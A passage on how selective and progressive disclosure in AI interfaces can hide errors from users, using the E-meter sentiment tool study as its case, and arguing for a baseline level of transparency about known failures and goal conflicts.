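Selective disclosure lets developers hide what users need to know, and they have an obvious motive to leave out whatever makes their product look bad. The E-meter shows how this could happen even without bad intentions. About a quarter of the 37 people who preferred the plain dial did so because they believed it took the context of their writing into account. It did not, since both versions used the same model. Leaving out the coloured words hid the errors and made the E-meter seem cleverer than it was.

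Progressive disclosure lets users ask for more detail, but it effectively withholds facts they would not think to ask about. The people who believed that the dial understood context, for example, would have had no reason to press a button for more information. Progressive disclosure is better suited to details that few people need and anyone can request, such as a full table of weights.

Some information should therefore appear even if no one asks for it. Cohen and colleagues call for a baseline level of transparency, so that users understand a system's purpose, how it works and how well it is likely to perform. That baseline should include known serious failures and any conflict between the AI's goals and the user's. Developers should also judge an omission by how it affects users' decisions rather than by the system's ratings, because hiding errors can improve ratings.

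A baseline explanation need not overload users. Springer and Whittaker planned to include a sentence explaining that the E-meter's rating came from the positive and negative weights of individual words, but users would see it only after pressing the button. Showing that sentence from the start, and adding that the E-meter ignored context, would have addressed the most common misunderstanding without colouring any words.
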